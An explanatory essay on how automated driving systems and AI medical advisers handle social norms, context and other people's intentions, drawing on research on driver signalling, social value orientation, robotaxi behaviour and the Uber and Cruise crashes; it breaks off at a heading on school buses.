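# Social and contextual competence in AI drivers and AI medical advisers, and how to test it

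## What driving and medical advice require beyond rules and facts

Social and contextual competence is the ability to understand other people and their circumstances and to act well on that understanding. Psychologists have studied it in humans for about a century. Edward Thorndike defined social intelligence in 1920 as the ability to understand people and "to act wisely in human relations", and Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Social Gaze of LLMs* that later definitions have alternated between emphasizing understanding and emphasizing action. Automated driving systems and AI medical advisers now need some version of this competence. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver, within set conditions. An AI medical adviser is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge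 amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Engineers can give an ADS the traffic code, and a language model picks up a great deal of medicine from its training text, but the code and the textbooks leave many ordinary situations unresolved.

*Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights*, on the British road-safety site Safe Driving for Life, describes a driver called Emily who is approaching some parked cars when another driver flashes his headlights. Emily says "He's flashing me through" and carries on. At the same moment, a third driver, waiting to turn right out of a side road, seems to react to the same flash and pulls out in front of her. She brakes hard and avoids a collision. Britain's Highway Code covers flashing headlights in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*. Under rule 110, drivers should flash only to let others know they are there.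 Under rule 111, they should not take a flash as an invitation to proceed, and should use their own judgement. Here, that means working out whom the man was flashing at and how the driver in the side road would interpret it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" The packet gives the general answer, which is that most adults can take it at the stated dose for a few days. The answer changes if the person has kidney disease, takes a blood thinner or is seven months pregnant. It also changes if the pain came on with numbness in the legs, or if the person really wants to know whether they can go back to lifting boxes tomorrow.

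The rule and the packet leave out social norms, context and human goals. Social norms are shared expectations, written or not, of how people do or should behave in a situation. Context is whatever about the particular scene or person changes which action is right. A contextual error is an answer that would be right in general but is wrong in that case. Human goals are what people are trying to get done, which they often do not state. Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, illustrate goals with an imagined toddler whose father stands at a closet door with his arms full of parcels. The child opens the door without being asked, having worked out what his father wanted and why the plan was about to fail.

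### What people will do and what they ought to do

Norms have the most exact theory of the three. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines them in terms of people's beliefs and preferences. A behavioural rule R is a social norm in a population P, for a type of situation S, if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies in S, and prefers to follow R only if they hold two beliefs. The first is that enough others follow R, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow R and will perhaps punish them if they don't.

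Letting a car merge in front of you fits the definition well. It costs a few seconds, and people do it partly because others do and because others would think badly of them if they didn't. Driving on the right is different. Bicchieri classes it as a convention, since nobody gains by departing from it, and the "ought" behind it is mere prudence. (Bicchieri keeps "social norm" for informal rules. Writers on driving tend to be looser.)

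*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, applies this distinction to driving. In the paper's terms, people have a well-founded empirical expectation that some drivers are drunk, since 30% of the drivers who died in US crashes in 2022 had a blood-alcohol level above 0.08%. The normative expectation is that nobody should drive drunk. Speeding shows the same gap. The gap has nearly closed for infant car seats, with 98.8% of American children under one riding in a seat in a 2021 survey.

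An ADS needs both kinds of expectation, one to predict what other road users will do and the other to decide how to drive. It would misjudge how soon an approaching car will reach the junction if it assumed that everyone keeps to the speed limit, but it would speed if it copied what people actually do. The same distinction plausibly applies to medical advice, although the paper does not discuss it. A good adviser expects many people to stop taking their tablets once they feel better, and still tells them to finish the course where that matters.

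Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add "furtherance" expectations, about what drivers could do to improve the system. After a minor freeway collision, one might expect the other driver to flee, think that both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder, and see that leaving at the next exit would be safer still. They call good driving Drivership and tie it to normative expectations that society at large shares and that a driver can physically meet. The average passenger car in 2021 needed 132 feet to stop from 60 mph, so an expectation that cars stop within 75 feet does not count. Drivership covers both safety and "socially-aware" behaviour, where nobody is likely to get hurt. Safety ranks first, so a safe manoeuvre can qualify even if it is discourteous, but a dangerous one cannot qualify by being courteous.

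The scheme gives designers a vocabulary, but it has weaknesses that the paper partly acknowledges. Some questions have no settled norm. In one survey, 19% of respondents thought hands-free phone calls at the wheel were dangerous, while 42% would have banned them. A lane change that counts as cutting someone off in one region is normal in another. Norms can also backfire. If insurers base premiums on how often drivers brake hard, drivers learn that they shouldn't, even though hard braking is a common way to avoid a crash. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Waymo, which has an interest in the standard used to judge AI drivers.

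### Four layers of rules

Norms are one of several kinds of rule that apply on the road. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) sorts these rules into four layers. The laws of physics limit what road users can do, legal rules cover what they must and must not do, advice covers what they should and should not do, and custom covers what they tend to do. Emily's near miss involved all four. Physics set her braking distance, and the law required everyone present to take care. Rules 110 and 111 are advice, but British drivers customarily flash their headlights to wave each other through anyway.

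The layers overlap and sometimes conflict. In the Highway Code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice, but a court may treat a breach of the advice as evidence against a driver. Customs vary by place. In the "Pittsburgh left", for example, a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. In an earlier survey that Tennant and colleagues cite, 88% of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules. Legal rules also have exceptions. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply with its Vehicle Code except where breaking a rule makes people safer.

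When the rules of the road conflict, human drivers use common sense and leave the rest to the police and the courts. This exasperated one engineer whom Tennant and colleagues interviewed, who complained that the law is incomplete and that people often work out who was liable only after a crash: "you cannot work like this in a robotic car. Tell me in advance!" *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of the field, warns that vehicles programmed only with the law may confuse the human drivers around them, who follow custom. Tennant and colleagues worry instead that developers who write custom into code will make its rules rigid, when those rules work because they are flexible.

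### Situation awareness

Knowing the rules in all four layers doesn't help a driver who has misread the scene. Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, the standard account of reading a scene, has three levels: perceiving the elements around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Emily perceived the flash correctly but went wrong at comprehension, when she took it as meant for her. This made her projection wrong too, and she expected the car in the side road to stay put.

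Endsley's model applies to any environment, including one with no other people in it. In *Modeling Social Situation Awareness in Driving Interactions*, Alalouf Klein, Sandhaus and colleagues (2024) extended it to encounters between drivers. In social situation awareness, each driver also has to keep track of how their own actions look to the other, because the other driver is assessing them too. The researchers put 85 pairs of people, in Israel and New York, in a shared virtual-reality simulator, where they met at intersections with unclear right of way. Nine pairs had to stop because of motion sickness. After each encounter, participants answered questions about both cars' position, speed, heading, signalling and right of way, and the researchers scored the answers against the simulator's log. This method measures awareness separately from outcome, so unlike a count of collisions, it can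 detect when one driver had no idea what the other was doing even though both got through the intersection unharmed.

### From input to action

An ADS goes through roughly the same levels many times a second. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes these steps in a reference design. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data, which a perception module uses to identify pedestrians and red lights and estimate the distance to the car ahead. The system then builds a predictive model, a branching set of futures that combines each of its possible actions with the possible reactions of everyone else. A planner rules out manoeuvres that are physically impossible or break traffic rules, weighs the rest for safety, comfort and progress, and sends the first action of the best plan to the brakes and steering.

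Real systems divide this work in different ways. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses sensor data for quick reactions and a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets rare and complicated scenes. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that the fast component is there because milliseconds matter when something appears from behind a parked car. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favour "end-to-end" networks, which turn sensor data into steering commands in one learned step. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo tried this too and concluded that a pure end-to-end system did not meet its safety bar.

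An ADS needs social understanding in at least two places. Its predictive model must estimate other road users' intent, meaning what they are about to do. When it chooses among permitted manoeuvres, it must also consider what people nearby expect and how they will interpret the vehicle's next move. In a modular design, engineers can look for faults in each of these places, but in an end-to-end network any social understanding is spread through the learned weights, and engineers mostly have to infer it from how the vehicle drives.

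A chatbot starts from much less. Stefik and Price describe how, during training, developers hide parts of a vast quantity of text and have the network fill them in. The network gets the words without the situation they were written in, and often without any sign of whether the writer was reliable. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. When a question arrives, the model generates a reply piece by piece, based on the conversation so far and any instructions or documents the operator has supplied. According to Sifakis, a well-designed message-answering agent should first establish what the sender wants, consider who they are and anticipate how they would react to different replies, then choose whether to answer, pass the message on or ask a clarifying question. An ordinary chatbot need not have a separate module for these steps, which happen to the extent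 that training has made the model produce text as if it had carried them out.

A medical chatbot needs social understanding before it answers, to judge whether the question contains enough information to answer at all. It has less evidence to work with than an ADS, which constantly observes the people around it, whether or not they mean to communicate anything. In a text conversation, the chatbot has only what the person thought worth typing, and someone asking about ibuprofen may not know that their kidneys are relevant.

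### What an examination takes for granted

Sifakis thinks that passing the tests we use to license drivers and doctors would tell us much less about a machine than about a person. A driving examiner sees a small sample of driving and assumes that the candidate has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, is aware of other drivers' intentions, and can make an ethical judgement in unforeseen circumstances. When a machine passes, the examiner learns only that its outputs matched a competent driver's under the test conditions. Sifakis also expects that an AI could pass final medical examinations as well as the students do, but he would still not let it practise, because multiple-choice questions do not test empathy, judgement, accountability or the ability to justify a decision.

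Stefik and Price retell a story from Fei-Fei Li's laboratory at Stanford about an early image-captioning system. After a run of accurate captions, the system described one photograph as "A man riding a horse down a street next to a building." The man and the horse were a bronze statue, and no examiner would think to check a human candidate for that mistake.

A driving examiner who watches someone handle a difficult junction infers that they can handle an easier one. Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which this inference failed for AI driving agents, because success in a hard scenario did not guarantee success in the same scenario with fewer vehicles. If a machine's competence is that uneven, a short test designed for humans samples the wrong things, however strictly the examiner marks it.

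The reply is that behaviour is what helps or harms people, and it can be tested directly. Nobody inspects a human candidate's mental model either. Sifakis asserts, but does not show, that a machine that passes a test has none of the understanding we credit to people. The best evidence in the argument, the failures in easier scenarios, came from watching what the agents did. Crash rates can also be compared without assuming anything about what a system understands. In a presentation at the machine-learning conference MLSys, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on the type, than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

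So the argument seems right about examinations but much weaker against behavioural evidence in general. The right behavioural evidence is hard to get. Crash counts are a poor measure of the socially-aware side of Drivership, since a vehicle can confuse everyone at a junction without hitting anything. Medical advisers have nothing like a mileage record, because the developer rarely learns what the person did after the chat. Sifakis adds that testers have no agreed way to tell when they have covered enough traffic situations, and that whether a chatbot's answer is correct often depends on who is interpreting it.

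Researchers have not yet done much to close this gap. Liu and colleagues reviewed 176 papers on systems that use language models to interpret human behaviour from video and sound. All of the systems perceived social cues in some form, but only 41.8% of the papers involved any social interaction. Most evaluations relied on static benchmarks, which have fixed inputs and an answer key. Such benchmarks can't include people's responses to what the system does, such as a driver flashing their headlights back or a patient mentioning their kidney disease only when asked.

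## How road users read and signal intentions

Road users respond to one another mostly by moving. When two drivers reach a junction together, one slows slightly, the other notices and keeps going, and within a second or two they settle who goes first. They often couldn't name the rule they followed, and sometimes no rule determines who should go first. In Germany, for example, traffic from the right goes first at unmarked junctions and left-turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic, so three cars can meet at a T-junction with each obliged to wait for another.

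Crosato, Tian and colleagues, in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish implicit signals from explicit ones. An implicit signal is a change in a road user's movement that also hints at what they intend to do, such as slowing down before a crossing. An explicit signal conveys information without changing the sender's movement, like the headlight flash that misled Emily.

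Barry Brown, a human-computer interaction researcher at Stockholm University, studied video of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States with Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen. Brown's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* lists the five basic elements of movement they identified: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, show urgency and display preferences.

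A driver who wants to move into a full lane asks for space by indicating, and asks more urgently by drifting toward the line. Another driver offers her space by slowing down to open a gap. She accepts by speeding up into it, but if she hangs back, the other driver will probably close it again. Stopping is the bluntest signal, because a driver who stops without having to is usually letting someone else go first.

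According to Crosato and colleagues, pedestrians judge an approaching car mainly by how far away it is and how soon it will arrive, and they rely more on distance. A car four seconds away is about 33 metres off at 30 km/h and about 67 metres off at 60 km/h, so more people step out in front of the faster car even though both leave the same time to cross. Pedestrians felt comfortable and set off quickly when a car slowed early and gently, and they took avoiding action when it braked hard. A car that crept toward them while yielding was harder to understand. Pedestrians also signal to drivers by looking at the car or stepping off the kerb. Because a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to look back, developers have tried putting lights and symbols on the outside. These help in experiments, but researchers haven't agreed on the best form.

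An ADS has to turn all this into numbers. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for vehicle research, describes a turn across traffic as clearing a "conflict zone" before the next car gets there. The ADS might require a margin of at least 2 seconds, or 5, while a car that held out for 10 might seem too timid. Safety alone can't determine the right margin, because other drivers also use it to judge what the car intends to do. If an oncoming driver slows to let the ADS turn and it stays put, the driver will reasonably conclude that it isn't going.

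### The halting problem

Early robotaxis were bad at reading and signalling intentions. In a 2023 study, Brown, Mathias Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while riding in self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one scene. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street, where there is no crossing. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, the car moves off again, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back opens a window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

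In terms of the five elements, the car made an offer by stopping, and the family declined it. The car in effect repeated the offer by standing still for 11 seconds until they accepted, then withdrew it while they were in the road. Brown and colleagues called this the halting problem. The stop itself is awkward, but the worse problem is that nobody can tell whether the car is yielding. In other clips, a car seemed to be waiting for another vehicle and then started just as that vehicle did, so both stopped again.

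The study can't show how often this happened, since people who film self-driving cars are probably more likely to upload the strange moments. The software has also changed a lot since then, but the group still sees similar problems. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, an account from March 2026, Brown describes filming self-driving cars in the United States, where four-way stops are common. The cars stop and wait a very long time before going. Sometimes they start at the same time as another car and then stop again.

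Human drivers react to small changes in each other's speed, and if one car sits still for a couple of seconds, the others assume they may go. By the time the ADS has worked out that it has priority, it may no longer have it in practice. Brown's colleague Hannah Pelikan says that human interaction has no "time-out mode". People can't suspend an encounter while they think, because others will read the delay as an answer. Pelikan also points out that a system needs to accelerate promptly when someone makes room for it.

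Other machines have this problem too. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. A robot would stop suddenly, the people near it would stop too, and then nobody knew whether to walk or wait. The robots could avoid collisions but did not fit smoothly into a public space. The study closely observed a few machines and did not measure the delay they caused.

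### Social value orientation

To take part in these exchanges, an ADS needs some estimate of how accommodating the other driver will be. The best-known way of modelling this borrows a measure from psychology, social value orientation (SVO), which expresses how much weight a person gives to others' interests against their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write it as an angle φ in a driver's utility function:

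U = cos(φ) · (own reward) + sin(φ) · (other's reward)

The reward includes delay, comfort, progress and distance from other cars. At φ = 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts their own and the other person's reward equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other person's. At −45° the driver is competitive and counts the other person's loss as a gain.

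Suppose yielding would delay a driver by 3 seconds, and going first would delay the other driver by 5. If we count each lost second as a reward of −1, yielding is worth −3 cos(φ) to the first driver and going first is worth −5 sin(φ). The driver yields when 3 cos(φ) is less than 5 sin(φ), so tan(φ) must be greater than 3/5, which puts φ above about 31°.

| Driver | φ | Value of yielding | Value of going first | Choice |
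|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −2.1 | +3.5 | Goes |
| Egoistic | 0° | −3.0 | 0 | Goes |
| Prosocial | 45° | −2.1 | −3.5 | Yields |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | −5.0 | Yields |

The threshold depends on how much time yielding would take from one driver and save the other. If yielding delayed a driver by 5 seconds and saved the other only 1, φ would have to exceed about 79° for the driver to give way, so even a prosocial driver would go first. The same person can therefore yield at one junction and go first at the next without any change in character.

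An ADS has to infer other drivers' φ from their behaviour. In the first example, a driver who yields must have a φ above 31°. Schwarting and colleagues use a continuous version of this inference. Their algorithm predicts the other car's path for each of many possible values of φ, and gives more weight to the values whose predictions are closest to the path the car actually follows. It then predicts what everyone will do next by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. This accounts for each driver responding to the other's response. The rewards come from recordings of human driving.

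The researchers tested the predictions on 92 merges in recorded traffic on US Highway 101. Their baseline model treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lane. Modelling the drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced the prediction error by 5%. Giving each driver the single value of φ that fitted them best reduced it by 18%, and updating φ throughout the merge reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers they were merging among.

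In one of these merges, the second driver is egoistic at first and leaves no room. A few seconds later the driver drops back, and their estimated φ rises. Once the first car is in, the second driver closes the gap and becomes egoistic again. Psychologists treat SVO as a fairly stable trait, but here it seems to describe how accommodating a driver is being at the moment. That may be all an ADS needs, but the estimate can fit a driver's movement without reflecting the reason for it. A driver who drops back because they are looking at their phone would be rated prosocial, and it would be a bad idea to pull out in front of them on that basis.

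The estimates are also accurate only while two cars are affecting each other. In a simulated merge, the algorithm's estimate was vague at first, settled on the true value as the cars closed in, and drifted away from it afterwards. The predictions were tested on human drivers, but the ADS itself merged and turned only in simulation. In the left-turn simulation, it waited for two egoistic cars to pass, then turned in front of an altruistic one that had slowed down.

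### Why always giving way fails

Designers also have to choose a φ for the ADS itself. A high φ may be less safe than it sounds. A car that always gives way should rarely hit anyone, but other people learn how a car behaves and adjust their own behaviour.

Game theorists model conflicts over right of way with the game of chicken, in which two players head for the same space. Each does best by going while the other gives way. If both give way, they lose a little time, and if neither does, they crash. Each player's best move depends on what they expect the other to do, so if one is known to always give way, the other will always go first.

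In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) applies this to crossing the street. In simplified form, a pedestrian gains by stepping out when p × C is less than W, where p is the chance that the driver won't stop, C is the harm from a collision and W is the inconvenience of waiting. With a human driver, p is small but C is enormous. The driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere, so people usually wait for some sign that the car is slowing. With a car that is almost certain to stop, p is close to zero, so the pedestrian gains by stepping out even when the wait would be short. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines that by 2050 this has gridlocked Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix. Gridlock would delay robotaxi passengers, but he doesn't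 regard it as all bad, because it might push cities toward neighbourhoods built around walking.

The argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes Millard-Ball's caveat that they may not be able to tell while driverless and human-driven cars share the streets, and will then wait as they do now. This uncertainty seems to give driverless cars less protection in San Francisco, where people can recognize a Waymo by its sensors.

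Some people there do exploit the cars' caution. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that drunk or angry people get in the way of Waymos, knowing that the software won't let a car move with someone too close. In January, a man punched a Waymo's windows for six minutes with three passengers inside. Support staff told them to stay in the car, which drove away only when the man stepped far enough back. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another passenger's car and tried the doors. The passenger said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his phone or wallet. These are cases of harassment, and they don't show that pedestrians in general have stopped waiting for a gap or that the gridlock Millard-Ball predicted has happened.

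A car that always gives way can also get stuck even when nobody takes advantage of it. Schwarting and colleagues point out that in congested traffic, a junction may never fully clear for a driver turning left. Someone has to slow down for the turning car, and it has to recognize this and go. Robots in crowds face a similar "freezing robot" problem. The robot predicts where each person might walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. In a dense crowd, the predictions leave no clear path, so the robot stops. People get through because they count on others to shift a little as they approach. A planner that treats everyone's path as fixed ignores this, and better sensors wouldn't correct the mistake.

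Stopping isn't always safe either. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that ADSs in cities need to move beyond passive fallbacks and be able to interact with the people around them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Most looked like other drivers' mistakes, but where the Waymo may have contributed, it had almost always been too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't cleared to use, where it stopped in the right lane. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

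In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, as any driver would. It was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in only six, and even then the driver behind should have left room to stop.

A car that never yields relies on everyone else to notice it in time and get out of its way, so two such cars that meet will crash. A driver looking the other way can't yield to it, and neither can a child who has run into the road.

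### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, quoted in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Ludwick says this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo also argues that assertive cars are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. One rider told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown, after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now finds that they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

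Some of the new behaviour breaks rules in ways that human drivers would recognize. At a multilane four-way stop, Bindley saw a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it without waiting its turn. Human drivers often do this, and researchers call it piggybacking. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as a breach of the rules that improves the flow of traffic. It is also relatively easy to program, because an ADS already tracks the order in which cars arrive. In terms of Tennant and colleagues' four layers, the car was following custom where it conflicts with the law.

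Some people dislike how Waymo's cars now drive. A man told Bindley that one began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front bumper in a crosswalk. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. In San Bruno, two police officers were discussing how human the cars' driving had become when a Waymo across the junction made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and a Waymo operator apologised through its speaker, but at the time California police couldn't cite a car without a driver. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* describes a related problem for claims handlers, who have to decide whether an ADS that edges into a junction at the same time as another car is showing acceptable assertiveness or breaching the duty of care.

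A San Francisco resident raised a different objection with Bindley. She makes rolling stops when she judges it safe, and she doesn't like being stuck behind a Waymo that halts completely on an empty street, as the company says it designs its cars to do. But she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. People tolerate small breaches partly because they trust the judgement behind them, and they may reasonably want more evidence before trusting software that makes the same choice in thousands of cars.

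The serious crashes so far don't suggest that assertive driving has made the cars dangerous. Understanding AI's review covers the months before and after Bindley's article, and the driving mistakes it found still tended to be overcautious. But the review looked at crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags, so it would not include a pedestrian who had to jump out of the way. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Determining whether assertive driving has made these more common would require comparing the number per mile before and after the change.

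### Responsive and rigid cars compared

"Timid" and "assertive" describe fixed habits, but the human exchanges described above depend on responding to the other person. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether drivers notice the difference between a fixed driving style and one that responds to them. They recruited 56 licensed drivers in New York City, six of whom dropped out with motion sickness. The other 50 drove in virtual reality through four kinds of junction with yield signs on both roads and no traffic lights. At each junction, a simulated ADS matched its speed to the driver's so that they would arrive together.

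The ADS behaved in one of three ways. The responsive version used a neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers, and repeatedly updated its decision on whether to go during each encounter. The never-yield version drove through. The always-yield version slowed and approached the junction at a low, constant speed. Each participant met every version at every kind of junction, for a total of 600 trials. The researchers analysed the 544 in which the participant had noticed the other car.

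Participants found the responsive car more relaxing and less stressful than either rigid one, and the never-yield car was the least relaxing and most stressful. But the always-yield car made people more hesitant than the other two, while the never-yield car caused no more hesitance than the responsive one. One participant said the never-yield car's firmness made the decision easy. Of the 34 who commented on that car, though, 20 called it aggressive and 15 reckless. A pushy car can therefore be clear but still unpleasant to meet, which is roughly the complaint about the new Waymos.

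The always-yield car did badly partly because it crept forward and never stopped to wait, so participants couldn't tell whether it was giving way or about to roll through. One called it "pushy aggressive". This fits Crosato and colleagues' finding about slow approaches, and it makes the experiment better evidence about ambiguous yielding than about courtesy. A car that braked early and came to a clear stop might have scored much better.

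Another participant was reminded of real Waymos. They said that at San Francisco's hilly junctions, they and the car would both wait for up to 30 seconds, and usually the human went first.

Participants also rated how familiar each car's behaviour felt, from 0 to 10. The responsive car averaged 8.3, against 7.4 for the never-yield car and 7.3 for the always-yield one. One driver gave the never-yield car a 10 because it drove like people they knew from New York, but also reported that it made them very stressed. What people expect other drivers to do can differ from what they think those drivers ought to do. An ADS trained on human driving will learn some behaviour that people expect and some that they think is right.

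The formal rules played little part in participants' decisions. At equal junctions in the United States, a driver who arrives at the same time as another must yield to the one on the right. Only four of the 50 participants mentioned this rule when asked how they decide, while 46 mentioned who arrived first. Many believed that priority depends on who is turning. An ADS that strictly followed the official rule would often surprise them.

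The experiment has limits. The participants were 27 years old on average, they knew that the other car was automated, and the results come from what they said about each encounter, not from how they drove. Each encounter also involved only two cars. Real negotiations often involve several road users, and benchmarks of negotiation have to include such cases.

### Courtesy without a reward for it

Yang and colleagues got responsive behaviour by copying people. Another approach is to see whether it emerges by itself. In self-play, one program controls many cars in a simulator and learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, with no examples of human driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen trained such a program on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope eventually to use it on a real car. The program earned rewards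 for reaching points on its route and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, red lights and harsh manoeuvres, but it got no reward for giving way to pedestrians.

The researchers set up 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, and the car stopped in 39% of them. When they had the pedestrian walk across instead, the car yielded in 85%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted driving across behind the pedestrian as yielding. The car did this in 71% of the scenes. It stopped before the crosswalk in only 14%, and in the remaining 15% it drove across in front of the pedestrian. A program that only avoided hitting moving objects would also pass behind people, and this one wasn't told which objects were pedestrians. Stopping for a person who is still on the kerb is better evidence of something like courtesy, and the car did that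 less than half the time.

The program developed its own way of deciding priority between cars. The researchers staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line changed the result in only one case. Bicchieri's idea of a convention helps explain this. When every car runs the same program, any consistent way of deciding who goes first will prevent crashes, and nothing favors the one people in Tartu use. A human driver on the side road would wait for the main-road car, see it slow down, and have to guess why.

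The program also relied on other road users to cooperate. In a separate simulator, where the other cars ran different software, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the deadlock.

The training traffic gives some idea of how much harm a car that won't give way can do. The researchers gave each car a randomly chosen collision penalty, so that some cars put avoiding crashes above all else and others gave it little weight. Cars with penalties in the lowest tenth were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other car's penalty made little difference.

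None of this settles what self-play can do, because the program was about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, and scored worse on the same driving benchmarks. Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Larger programs with longer training may behave more consistently, though it's hard to see why size alone would teach them the local convention. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. They haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line, so for stop lines they propose combining self-play with recordings of human drivers.

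## Recognising when a scene changes the ordinary rules of the road

A yield line always means the same thing, but other cues change what a driver may do only while they last. In the United States, a driver can usually pass a bus stopped at the kerb, but passing a school bus is illegal in all 50 states while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out.

When a scene changes the ordinary rules of the road, an ADS must detect the cue, interpret it in context, identify which rule it overrides, and keep to that interpretation until the situation ends.

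| Step | Stopped school bus | Coned-off freeway lane | Police holding traffic back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the cue | Flashing red lights, extended stop arm | Cones, closure signs | Patrol cars with lights on, driving slowly across the lanes |
| Understand it | Children may be crossing | People may be working in the lane | Something ahead isn't safe to reach yet |
| Know what it overrides | Drivers may go when the way is clear | Drivers may use any marked lane | Drivers may overtake slower traffic |
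| Keep to it | Until the lights go off and the arm folds away | Until the cones end | Until the patrol cars let traffic go |

The fix depends on which step failed, even though a bystander sees much the same thing in each case, a car going where it shouldn't. Better cameras won't help a car that detected the stop arm, waited a few seconds and then drove on.

### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two older crashes are easier to analyse than the recent incidents, because official reports explain what the software did. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle,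 and with each switch it stopped using the record of her earlier movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. When it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in that delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

The car detected her, but the software didn't identify what she was or what she was doing. In Bicchieri's terms, the design treated a normative expectation, that people should cross at crosswalks, as if it were an empirical one. The NTSB mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also criticized Uber's safety culture.

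In the Cruise crash, the software followed the usually sound rule of moving out of traffic after a minor collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet because, according to the recall report Cruise filed with the federal regulator that November, the software had misclassified the impact as a side-on collision and started to pull over with her underneath.

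Exponent, an outside engineering firm, later found that one of the car's side cameras had her legs in view, and that the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A human driver who had just watched her go down in front of the car wouldn't have needed to see her legs to know she must be somewhere nearby, and would have stayed put until they found out where. Cruise responded by making the car remain stationary after crashes like this one.

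### School buses

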